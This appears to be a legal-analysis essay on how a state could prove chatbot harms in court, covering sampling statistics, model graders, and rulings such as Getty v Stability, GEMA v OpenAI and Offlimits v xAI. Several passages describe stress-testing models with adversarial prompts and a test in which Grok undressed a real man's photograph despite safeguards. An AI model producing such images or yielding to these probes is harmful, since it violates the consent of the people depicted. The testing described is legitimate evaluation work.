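The 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance is a scientific convention and is stricter than the civil burden of proof. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about a cold remedy, the Supreme Court recognised that experts can infer that a drug causes harm without statistically significant data. A state could make the same argument about a chatbot, though it would prefer to have statistically significant data.

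### Why repeated prompts don't count

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. An expert who asks a model the same question 490 times learns a lot about how it answers that question but little about how it answers others. Rewording the question slightly doesn't help much, because a model that fails on one wording will often fail on the others.

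Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent trials the data are worth:

effective trials = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of replies to each prompt (or family of similar prompts), and ρ measures how alike those replies are, from 0 (no more alike than replies to different prompts) to 1 (always the same result). If the state's expert asks 49 questions ten times each, for 490 replies, and ρ is 0.1, the replies give as much information as about 258 independent trials. If ρ is 0.5, they give as much as about 89. Using 490 different questions avoids this loss and costs little more.

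Kaur gives a less obvious example of a single trial: an expert might send a chatbot a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, until it says something terrible. A second trial requires someone, preferably a different person, to start again from scratch.

The expert should also try the same method on models the state considers safe. If it gets a dangerous reply from an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and from an acceptable one 85 per cent of the time, a dangerous reply from the defendant's model is very weak evidence that the model is unsafe. General Motors made a similar point in the brake case.

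### Graders that are themselves models

Someone has to read the replies and decide which are failures. Dietitians are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model. A model grader can miss bad replies and can also flag good ones. On average, the tester will see

measured rate = (share of bad replies caught × true rate) + (share of good replies flagged × (1 − true rate))

If the grader catches 90 per cent of bad replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones, the two versions above, with true failure rates of 16 and 10 per cent, would appear to fail 18.6 and 13.5 per cent of the time. Because this gap is smaller, the state would need about 810 trials of each version instead of 490. The grader is close to useless on its own for rare failures. If 1 reply in 10,000 were bad, it would flag about 500 good replies for every bad one.

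Testers can correct for a grader's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of replies, using it to estimate the grader's two error rates, and then calculating the true rate with a margin of error. The correction can go wrong if the grader makes different mistakes on different versions. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80 per cent accurate on each, but one appears to fail 60 per cent of the time and the other 46 per cent. This happened in one study, where graders often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harmful behaviour, but rarely did so with other models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method that allows for a grader being better at some kinds of reply than others.

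Using a better grader helps but doesn't solve the problem. In the tests reported in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the weakest grader changed its verdict 32 per cent of the time when the testers swapped the order of the two answers. Much stronger graders still did so 12 to 15 per cent of the time. A majority vote among several copies of the same model added less accuracy than one might expect, because the copies tended to make the same mistakes.

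A state would do best to screen the replies with a model, then pay clinicians to read every reply it flagged and a random sample of the rest. The clinicians shouldn't know which version produced each reply. The state should avoid grading ChatGPT with one of OpenAI's own models, since researchers have found that models tend to rate their own writing higher.

### Using developers' published tests

Developers publish safety test results when they release models, and either side might want to use them in court, but many are too vague for that. Kaur reviewed nine documents reporting such results and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. None of the nine documents reported how independent the tests were.

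Precise results can still be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts, a rate per prompt of somewhere between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. But it had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful, so nobody can calculate from the published figures how often a user would have received a harmful response. The company presumably could. Chouldechova and colleagues say that mistakes of this kind are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records. A state should therefore ask for the individual responses and grades as well as the summary.

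Kaur is probably right that critics who come close to calling AI safety tests worthless go too far. A set of 299 independent tests is unlikely to miss a failure that happens about 1 per cent of the time, and seven of the eight test sets in Kaur's study were at least that large. But a set of 520 prompts has a 59 per cent chance of missing a failure that happens once in 1,000 times. Tests of the current size can support a case about bad advice that users get fairly often, but not one about catastrophic behaviour that may happen once in a million uses. A state suing over such behaviour would have to rely on other evidence, such as internal warnings and the circumstances of past incidents.

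### Trivago's hotel prices

A failure is much easier to measure when it can be checked with arithmetic. In 2018 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces consumer law, sued Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices. For each hotel, the site showed one offer in large green type and the others less prominently. The ACCC said this led people to think that the green offer was the cheapest or otherwise the best. But Trivago's algorithm chose that offer partly by how much each booking site paid Trivago per click.

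Each side in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020) hired a computer scientist. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment, the two experts worked from the algorithm's source code and Trivago's data for three dates and four cities. They agreed that the algorithm had chosen a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in 66.8 per cent of listings. In those listings, a difference in payment per click usually explained the choice better than any other factor.

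Price differences were mostly small. The green offer was within 1 per cent of the cheapest in 63.1 per cent of listings and within 10 per cent in 88.7 per cent. In the other 11.3 per cent, it cost over 10 per cent more.

The experts disagreed about how much the payments mattered. The ACCC's expert, Mr Bajanov, trained a model to predict which offers had won, and found that the payment had a relative importance of 53 to 59 per cent and the price about 1 per cent. Trivago's expert, Professor Parkes, changed the inputs to the real algorithm and observed how the results changed. He put price at 46 to 60 per cent and payment at 34 to 45 per cent. He compared Bajanov's method to studying flats in a neighbourhood where they all cost about the same. Price would seem not to matter, but only because the landlords had all had to match the going rate.

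The judge, Mark Moshinsky, didn't have to choose between the methods. He said that they answered different questions and that the payment was very significant under either. He did not accept Trivago's claim that one of the algorithm's inputs measured the quality of booking sites' pages, because the company called no employees to testify. Parkes also examined 85 listings he had collected himself and found that the more expensive green offers tended to come with better extras, such as free breakfast. The judge pointed out that Parkes hadn't put a value on the extras.

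Trivago lost its appeal (ACCC, *trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*), and in April 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million (*Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)*, 2022).

The ACCC had some advantages that a state suing a chatbot company won't have. Anyone can see whether one price is lower than another, so nobody needed a grader. The algorithm's choices were in the records, and the experts could rerun them. The state can still copy the procedure, in which the two experts wrote a joint report on nine agreed questions, listing where they agreed and disagreed, and then gave evidence together. This left the judge with one real technical dispute, which he was able to avoid deciding.

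### Microsoft's video

Sometimes a government needs only one working example to show that something is possible. At its antitrust trial, Microsoft insisted that nobody could remove Internet Explorer from Windows 98. The government's expert, Edward Felten, and two assistants wrote a program to do it. According to *Testimony of Edward W. Felten*, the program deleted the browser's icon and main file, changed the Windows settings that called on it, and modified two shared files. Felten ran it on several computers, installed the rival Netscape browser and saw no loss of stability.

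Microsoft responded on February 1, 1999 by playing a video in court meant to show that Felten's program only hid the browser and slowed Windows down. According to CNN Money's *Feds question MSFT video* (1999), James Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, testified that he had run the same tests himself and could vouch for the results.

*Witnesses in Wonderland* (Nocera, 1999) describes what happened next. Felten and his assistants had noticed that the title bar still showed Internet Explorer's name, which his program should have changed. David Boies, the government's lead lawyer, froze the video at that point, and Allchin conceded that "I do not think the Felten program has been run." The next day Allchin blamed other software on the computer, which Kennedy identifies as a program for the Prodigy online service. Boies then showed that an icon had vanished partway through what looked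 like one continuous test. Allchin couldn't say whether the video showed one computer or several, and Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson asked how he could rely on it.

Tech Monitor reported that Microsoft worked through much of the night on a new video, using six new laptops, while government lawyers and experts watched. The video did show that a user could still browse the web after running Felten's program. But Microsoft had to leave out one segment, and Allchin admitted that he hadn't been able to test for the slowdown.

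The first video might have survived if Microsoft had recorded which computer it was using and what was on it, then filmed without cuts. An expert testing a chatbot for a court should likewise log the model version, hidden instructions and settings for every run, keep every reply, including the harmless ones, and let the other side watch if possible.

Judge Jackson later found that a revised version of Felten's program made Windows slightly faster. He accepted that the original had missed some ways of opening the browser but didn't hold this against Felten, because only Microsoft knew them all. A state's expert who overlooks a hidden filter in ChatGPT could ask for the same allowance.

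## How judges have ruled on claims about model behaviour

By December 2026 few judges had ruled on how a generative AI model behaves, and most of those rulings came from private suits over copyright, trade marks, defamation or a death. Private parties can't issue investigative subpoenas, but like an attorney general, they must persuade a judge that a model did something and that it matters for other users.

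| Case | Court | Claim about the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Georgia, May 2025 | ChatGPT invented an accusation | OpenAI won without a trial |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Florida, May 2025 | A chatbot contributed to a teenager's death | Judge let the case continue; later settled |
| Concord v. Anthropic | California, May 2025 | Claude reproduces song lyrics | Judge ordered a sample of five million records |
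| Getty Images v. Stability AI | London, November 2025 | Stable Diffusion adds Getty's watermark to pictures and is itself an illegal copy | Getty won narrowly on watermarks and lost on copying |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich, November 2025 | OpenAI's models contain song lyrics | GEMA mostly won; appeal pending |
| Offlimits v. xAI | Amsterdam, March 2026 | Grok undresses people in photographs | Temporary ban, backed by fines |

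### Whether ordinary users would see it

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, puts a grey "Getty Images" or "iStock" watermark on the previews on its websites. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts, sometimes added a garbled version of the watermark to its images. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court judge, Joanna Smith, first had to decide whether any ordinary user in the UK had ever received an image with such a watermark.

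Because Stability AI hadn't argued that the problem was too small to matter, Getty only had to show that, for each version of the model, at least one UK user had probably received a picture with each watermark. It didn't have to prove how often this happened.

Getty's solicitors and its expert, Hany Farid, tried several kinds of prompt. Some were long captions copied from Getty's website, and others were the same captions reworded by ChatGPT. A Getty witness also made up captions in the same style, such as one about an imaginary Fred Smith of the Philadelphia Eagles. A few short prompts included "news photo" or "vector art", phrases she thought might produce a watermark. The older versions of the model produced many watermarks.

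Stability's expert, Professor Brox, likened the experiment to an adversarial attack, a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. He said it proved that some prompts could produce watermarks but didn't show how often watermarks appeared. Farid agreed that it couldn't measure probability.

Stability also had a random sample of 10,000 prompts that real users had typed on three days in 2025. None matched ten or more words of a Getty caption, and the only match of five or more was "a flower in the middle of the desert". Getty had pointed to its own image generator, whose users pasted in captions at a rate of about 15 in 10,000. Under cross-examination, Getty's witness accepted that Stable Diffusion's users behaved differently.

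The judge dismissed most of the experiment as contrived. She accepted the short prompts because Getty could show real people using the same words. A Reddit user had asked for "vector art" of a factory and posted the results, which had the iStock watermark. Someone else had used "news photo" to get a picture of Donald Trump behind bars. That picture came from a version of the model that wasn't part of the case, but the judge thought it reasonable to infer that UK users had typed the phrase too. She also accepted examples from abroad, since nobody suggested that the model worked differently in different countries.

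A handful of Reddit posts helped Getty more than its expert's captions did. A state can protect its own tests by taking the prompts from the company's logs, or at least by finding a real user who typed something similar. It should also be ready to call that user as a witness. The judge said the messages Getty received about watermarks had limited value because Getty had blacked out the senders' names and called none of them as witnesses.

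### Admissions, messages and unread logs

Stability's internal messages also helped Getty. In July 2022, before the model's release, a prompt engineer wrote that something like a Getty watermark was appearing in architectural pictures "maybe once every 20-25 instances". In September the chief executive received a notice that prompts with the phrase "vector art" very often produced iStock watermarks. Stability conceded at trial that the first versions had produced a "non-trivial" number of watermarks. The judge relied on that concession, the messages and the real examples to find that UK users of those versions had probably seen both marks.

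Getty lost on two later versions, SD XL and 1.6, where the messages helped Stability AI. In March 2023 the company's staff had treated watermarks as a reason to delay the launch of SD XL and had discussed removing watermarked images from the training data. Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord and found no real user who had got a watermark from either version after release. They also made 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce a watermark, and none succeeded. A separate set of tests produced four watermarked pictures, but the judge gave them no weight because the prompts were captions or close to captions.

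Stability held a better source of evidence, more than 243 million pictures that people had made on its DreamStudio website. Getty's lawyers dropped their request for the pictures after Stability's lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive. Getty later told the judge that it would have acted differently if Stability had openly denied the claim. She rejected this argument, writing that Getty "chose not to utilise an available repository of evidence" and that it had the burden of proof whether Stability denied the claim or merely declined to admit it.

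The transfer would have taken less than three weeks, and Getty could have asked for a random sample instead. AI developers, whose logs are far larger, will make the same argument about cost to state lawyers. If the lawyers accept it, their own case will probably be weaker at trial.

Getty's victory was small, and the law firm CMS describes it as covering only isolated, historic watermarks. But in a short December 2025 ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the same High Court judge refused Stability permission to appeal against her findings about UK users. She said she had reviewed the evidence in detail and saw no prospect of another court overturning those findings. Technical findings based on messages, concessions and real examples are hard to overturn.

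### What a model contains

Getty also claimed that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. Getty argued that the model was the product of illegal copying because Stability had copied its photographs to train it. It didn't claim that the model's weights contained any of the photographs.

The judge accepted Brox's evidence that the weights couldn't hold the training data. One training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte weights file. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" and held that something that had never contained a copy couldn't be an infringing copy.

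A week later, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known authors. GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple questions, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) reports that OpenAI admitted this could happen by accident, but said that its models learn only patterns and statistical relationships and that the output depended on what the user typed.

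The judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, and both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on them. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the judges also drew on research into memorisation, in which a model learns particular pieces of its training data well enough to reproduce them. They didn't require GEMA to show where in the weights the lyrics were. They were satisfied that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Both the memorised lyrics and ChatGPT's answers counted as copies, according to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025).

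The two courts had different evidence, which helps explain why they seem to contradict each other about how models work. Getty had conceded that the weights stored none of its photographs, and it offered no proof that the model had memorised one. GEMA showed lyrics that the model had output. The experts in London agreed that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual images, usually ones that appeared many times in training. Brox's calculation shows that a model can't store everything, but it could still store some images.

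Researchers can test whether a model has memorised a particular text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's models, had memorised almost all of a few books, including the first Harry Potter novel. The largest models hadn't memorised most of the books tested. In Getty's case, the experts agreed that Stable Diffusion had learned Getty's watermark from repeated examples, which is also memorisation. This didn't help Getty's copyright claim, because Getty had sued over the watermark as a trade mark.

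The Munich approach would suit a state that accuses a developer of storing people's private records in a model. The state would show that the model reproduces a long passage exactly when asked a simple question, and that the passage was in the training data. It could do this without examining the weights. The method won't work for a tendency such as flattery, because there is no original text to compare with the output.

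According to Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, the court refused OpenAI's request for six months to comply and found the company at least negligent because it had known about the risk of memorisation since 2021 or earlier. Developers publish a lot of research on how their models fail, and a state can cite it to show that a developer knew about a risk.

In July 2026 the same court largely sided with GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. A central question was whether the AI stores the songs, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026). *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that Suno denied copying them directly but admitted using "Forever Young", one of the six songs in the case, while developing its model. That ruling isn't final either. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to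 the EU's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers.

In England, the judge let Getty appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" was "a pure question of law". Getty was due to argue the point in the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal judges can settle the question by interpreting a 1988 statute, without hearing more evidence about the model's weights.

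### Warnings and absolute promises

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. This was false, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in a Georgia radio host's defamation suit. According to Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025), she held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position couldn't have taken ChatGPT's reply as fact. She noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it sometimes gets things wrong, as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025).

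She also found that OpenAI had not been negligent or acted with "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring that possibility, according to the ABA Journal. BigLaw Reporter's *OpenAI wins landmark defamation case over ChatGPT’s alleged false output* says OpenAI's lawyers had stressed its work to reduce false answers. Walters argued in effect that a careful company wouldn't release a system that makes things up, but the judge didn't accept this. His case would have been stronger if he could have named a precaution that OpenAI had skipped.

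Warnings will also be a standard defence to a state's deception claim. They worked well when the user was a journalist checking a document for a story. They should work less well when the user is a 13-year-old who has confided in a chatbot for months, or when the company's advertising promises a team of experts in your pocket. A notice that answers may be inaccurate also doesn't warn users that the chatbot may encourage self-harm.

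A company can't show that it has reduced its false answers without having counted them, so a state that faces this defence should ask for the counts, which could also help the state's case.

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, went much further than a warning, as the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) records. In late December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of his social network X could edit posted images with Grok. Over the next 11 days Grok produced about three million sexualised images, by an estimate that the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made from a sample. The companies said that they added safeguards in January. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, didn't believe the safeguards worked, and asked a court for an emergency order.

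On March 6 the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed intimate images of real people without consent. On March 9, after meeting the lawyers, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man, and Grok produced a video of him undressing without checking for his consent. The lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results, and Offlimits sent examples the day before the hearing. IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes* (2026) reports that lawyers demonstrated Grok live in court, but the judge's reasons cite only screenshots.

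The companies said they had repeated the prompts through X and Grok had refused. The judge found this insufficient. That was right, because a model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time, and X was only one of the ways to use Grok.

The companies' other statements did them more harm. They told the judge that sexual images of children were impossible to generate, but also said that nobody could technically guarantee 100 per cent compliance. They admitted that they had never tested prompts giving a child's age, because the law forbids it. The judge also couldn't see why the January safeguards apparently left out Grok's separate app.

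The judge banned xAI from generating images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. X may not offer Grok on its platform while xAI breaks that first ban. Each company faces fines of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. The judge remarked that the companies would never have to pay if their safeguards worked as well as they claimed.

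In these emergency proceedings, Offlimits had only to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards, not prove how often they failed. An American state usually has to show more to get a preliminary injunction. But in any court, a single failure disproves a claim that failure is impossible. This may help California if it can prove that OpenAI promised constant oversight of its experiments. If a company says its failures are rare, the state has to measure how often they happen, which is much harder.

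### Leaving the technology for later

In the Garcia case, Megan Garcia alleged that a Character.AI character had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the character's replies. Judge Anne Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss, before anyone had given evidence about the chatbot. In a passage quoted by Legal Newsline, she wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech.

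The judge held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's output, according to the Free Speech Center. She also let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as missing age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. A state could likewise base its own claims on an app's design.

Whether a chatbot's output is speech may depend partly on how the chatbot works. Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, told MLex that a chatbot's words lack the "expressive intent" that goes into a book or a song. Character Technologies could have answered with evidence at summary judgment, but the case settled first. The free-speech group FIRE opposes the ruling and calls its First Amendment analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks early wins like this one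 may give plaintiffs false hope about how such suits will end (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

Concord and other music publishers had a more practical dispute with Anthropic over how many of Claude's conversations they needed to see. Anthropic wanted to hand over a smaller sample than the publishers asked for, and each side had a statistical argument. If one conversation in 20,000 involved song lyrics, a sample of one million would include about 50 such conversations, so an estimate of the rate could easily be off by a quarter. A sample of five million would include about 250, and the likely error would fall to about an eighth.

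Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen chose a sample size of five million, after striking part of the statement by Anthropic's expert because an AI tool had garbled a citation. To choose a sample size, a judge has to consider how rare the conduct is and how much error is tolerable. A state can raise both questions at this stage, long before a jury hears them.

### Where judges go wrong

Judges often explain AI by comparing it to something familiar, and the comparison can decide the case. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, likened authors who objected to the training of Anthropic's models to people complaining that schools teach children to write. Two days later, in a suit against Meta, another federal judge there, Vince Chhabria, called the comparison inapt because one person can use a model to produce countless competing works. In Getty Images's suit against Stability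 AI, the judge, Joanna Smith, set aside all the analogies Stability offered and worked from the experts' joint statements.

Another source of error is that courts, lawyers and scholars use the word "memorisation" for different things, as A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann point out in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025). By their definition, a model has memorised a text if someone can extract a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it. In their view, the model then contains a copy, whatever prompt was needed to extract it. The Munich court reasoned in much the same way. The London judge wrote early in her judgment that the model "does not store training data", which is broader than what the experts had agreed. Her result didn't depend on this statement, because Getty had already conceded that the model stored none of its photographs.

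The Amsterdam judge made a smaller mistake. The judge wrote that the video was made on the day the companies' lawyers sent their categorical denial, but elsewhere in the ruling dated the denial to March 6, three days before the video. The companies could hardly base an appeal on this mistake, since they maintained the denial at the hearing.

The weakest reasoning in the Getty judgment concerns the later versions of Stable Diffusion. The judge inferred that the filters on their training data must have been good enough "to preclude the possibility" of watermarks in ordinary use. But the experts had agreed that no filter was perfect, and Getty had produced watermarks with both versions, though only by using unusual prompts. Stability itself relied on an article saying that people made two million images a day through its official channels. If one in a million had a watermark, there would have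 been about 700 a year worldwide, and someone in Britain would quite likely have received one. For the oldest versions, the judge had reasoned that even a small fraction of the total was probably a very considerable number of images.

She was still entitled to rule that Getty hadn't proved its case. Getty admitted that it had attempted no statistical analysis, so she had no rate to multiply by the number of images. Farid had told the court that he could measure the probability with far more prompts and far more images per prompt, but nobody had run that experiment.

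## The government's own expert witnesses

An attorney general suing an AI developer needs an expert who measures the model's behaviour well before trial, and carefully enough that a judge will let the jury hear the results. Getty lacked such an expert.

### From hiring to cross-examination

Most witnesses can only describe what they saw or heard, but an expert witness can also give opinions, such as that a chatbot's replies would endanger a teenager. The side that wants the opinion hires the expert, usually by the hour, and legal ethics rules forbid a fee that depends on winning.

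In federal court, a hired expert has to write a report containing every opinion they will give, the data behind it, their recent publications and testimony, and their fee. The other side usually gets the underlying files too. *Case Management Order No. 18* (2024), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set the schedule for the federal social media addiction litigation, covered experts' work files as well as the documents they had reviewed. An expert who has tested a chatbot should therefore expect to hand over every prompt and reply, including the runs that help the company.

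The company's lawyers then question the expert under oath in a deposition, normally for up to seven hours, looking for admissions. In a California case about a diabetes drug, the plaintiffs' expert relied on one study and conceded that its key result "could have been chance." The trial judge excluded his testimony, and the appeals court agreed.

After the depositions, each side can ask the judge to exclude the other's experts. The experts who are not excluded testify at trial. The side that hired them questions them first, and the other side then cross-examines them about their methods, their fees and any past statements that conflict with their testimony.

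### Rule 702 and the model evaluator

The federal test for expert testimony comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit by families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to check an expert's methods before a jury hears the results. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known error rate is, whether there are standards for using it and whether the field generally accepts it.

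Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified expert testify if the opinion will help the judge or jury, rests on enough data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has explicitly required the side offering the expert to show that the testimony probably meets all of these requirements. That was already the law, but many judges had been leaving these questions to the jury, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers who draft the rules.

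An expert who tests AI models can find it hard to state the error rate. If the state's expert says that 2 per cent of ChatGPT's replies to questions about crash diets were dangerous, the judge will want to know the margin of error and how often the grader was wrong. Nobody will know how often the grader was wrong if another language model did the grading and no clinician checked a sample.

Publishing the method helps, but AI researchers often post papers without peer review, and a company can find published criticism of most popular safety tests. Testimony based on a sound method can still fail on fit. If the state claims that ChatGPT endangered teenagers in June 2026, tests of the December version prove little unless the expert can show that the two versions behave alike.

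Judges look closely at experts' methods. Plaintiffs who blamed the weedkiller paraquat for their Parkinson's disease had only one expert on whether it could cause the disease, the statistician Martin Wells. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois held a four-day hearing on his methods. In 2024 the judge excluded his testimony, largely because he hadn't justified how he chose and combined studies, and that ended the test cases. An AI evaluator who dropped some prompts partway through a test without recording why would be open to the same objection.

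Strong credentials don't protect an expert from being excluded. The judge in *In re Acetaminophen* (S.D.N.Y. 2023), a case about a painkiller and autism, called all the experts "eminently qualified" but excluded all five who testified for the plaintiffs, which left the plaintiffs with no admissible evidence of causation. Foley & Lardner's *Acetaminophen MDL* (2024) describes the decision as one of the first to apply the amended rule. Appeals courts overturn such rulings only when the trial judge has abused their discretion, so a state whose expert is excluded probably won't get the ruling reversed.

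Judges often admit expert testimony more readily when they will decide the case themselves, since they can ignore a weak opinion later. States set their own rules for expert testimony. Florida's courts use the *Daubert* test, while California's follow *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which has judges exclude opinions that are speculative or don't follow from the material the expert relied on.

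### Invented citations in Minnesota

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota's attorney general lost the testimony of an AI expert who had relied on AI to prepare it. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged a state law against using deepfakes to influence elections. In October 2024, they asked a federal judge to block the law, and the state had three weeks to respond. It filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology.

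Hancock's declaration cited two journal articles that don't exist and credited a third to the wrong authors. He admitted using GPT-4o to help draft it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota court rejects expert testimony tainted by AI-generated citations*. The state conceded the errors and asked to file a corrected version, but the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) opposed the request.

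Judge Laura Provinzino refused the request and excluded the declaration in January 2025, without needing to find anything wrong with the expert's opinions about deepfakes. She wrote that his citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this court," as quoted in Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025).

The mistake did Minnesota less harm than it might have. On the same day, the judge refused to block the law for reasons unrelated to Hancock. She found that the law probably didn't cover Kohls's labelled parodies and that Franson had waited too long to sue. An appeals court affirmed in February 2026, according to Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*. But if the judge had reached the free-speech question, the state would have had one fewer expert to defend the law. Any lawyer who faces Hancock in future can also read the jury what the judge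 wrote about him.

The judge thought lawyers may now have to ask their experts whether they used AI, according to Legal AI Governance. The problem recurred in a federal case in Washington State, where a plaintiff's lawyer admitted helping to prepare expert reports with two AI tools that she said she didn't understand, and the experts apparently didn't check the citations. The judge excluded a report because the invented citations made its opinions inherently unreliable, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). An expert on language models will almost certainly use them to write test prompts, grade replies or draft text, and needs to keep a record of where and how.

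### Experts in the social media cases

The social media litigation is the closest guide to how judges will treat expert testimony about software's effects on people. Two judges in California handled the main challenges to that testimony, Carolyn Kuhl in state court in Los Angeles and Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in federal court in Oakland, where the attorneys general also sued Meta.

Meta, Snap, TikTok and Google asked Judge Kuhl to exclude all eleven of the private plaintiffs' experts on general causation, which is whether social media can harm teenagers at all, rather than whether it harmed a particular teenager. She let ten testify, at least in part, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025).

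The companies' broadest argument was that no expert could separate the effect of features such as infinite scrolling from the effect of other users' posts, for which the law protects them from liability. In *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court answered that the experts didn't have to show that the posts were harmless. Many of the studies had found harm regardless of what the teenagers were looking at, which suggested that the features were responsible.

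The companies also attacked the experts' use of the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether a correlation reflects cause and effect. One expert, Gary Goldfield, hadn't applied them since graduate school. Another, Jean Twenge, had learned about them from a blog post by a fellow expert in the case. The judge admitted both, because they knew their field and the companies hadn't shown that either expert had misapplied the criteria.

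She relied on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), in which a California appeals court considered a scientist's estimate that a worker's exposure to diesel exhaust would cause about 2,900 to 3,900 extra cancers per million people. No study had linked the exhaust to the worker's type of cancer. The court held that an expert could infer a link from the available evidence, since the first victims of a new hazard shouldn't lose merely because scientists haven't finished studying it. The ruling is useful to a state suing over chatbots, because there is much less research on them than on social media.

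Judge Kuhl barred Goldfield from telling the jury what the companies "knew or should have known," and barred the psychiatrist Kara Bagot from telling it what they intended. Both could still discuss internal documents that supported their scientific opinions. The neuroscientist Eva Telzer couldn't rely directly on unpublished work if she hadn't handed over data the companies had requested.

She excluded only Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who harm themselves and had advised Meta on the subject. Rubaek hadn't reviewed the research systematically, and the plaintiffs couldn't point to a method that led from her patients to an opinion about notifications or beauty filters. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, could testify that the design encouraged excessive use, but not that the use made anyone ill. A state suing over a chatbot could easily hire one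 witness of each kind, a computer scientist who can count flattering replies and a psychiatrist who has treated delusional users, and still have nobody who can connect the replies to the delusions.

The ruling on Béjar's tests may matter more to a chatbot case. After leaving Meta, he tested whether Instagram's safety features worked as advertised. The companies objected that his tests couldn't show what caused mental illness. The judge agreed, but accepted the tests as evidence of whether the features worked. Béjar's work had no academic support, but security staff at technology companies routinely test products this way. Professional chatbot testers could make the same argument in California. However, Béjar was trying to show that safeguards failed, and an opinion about how often a chatbot fails would still need proper sampling.

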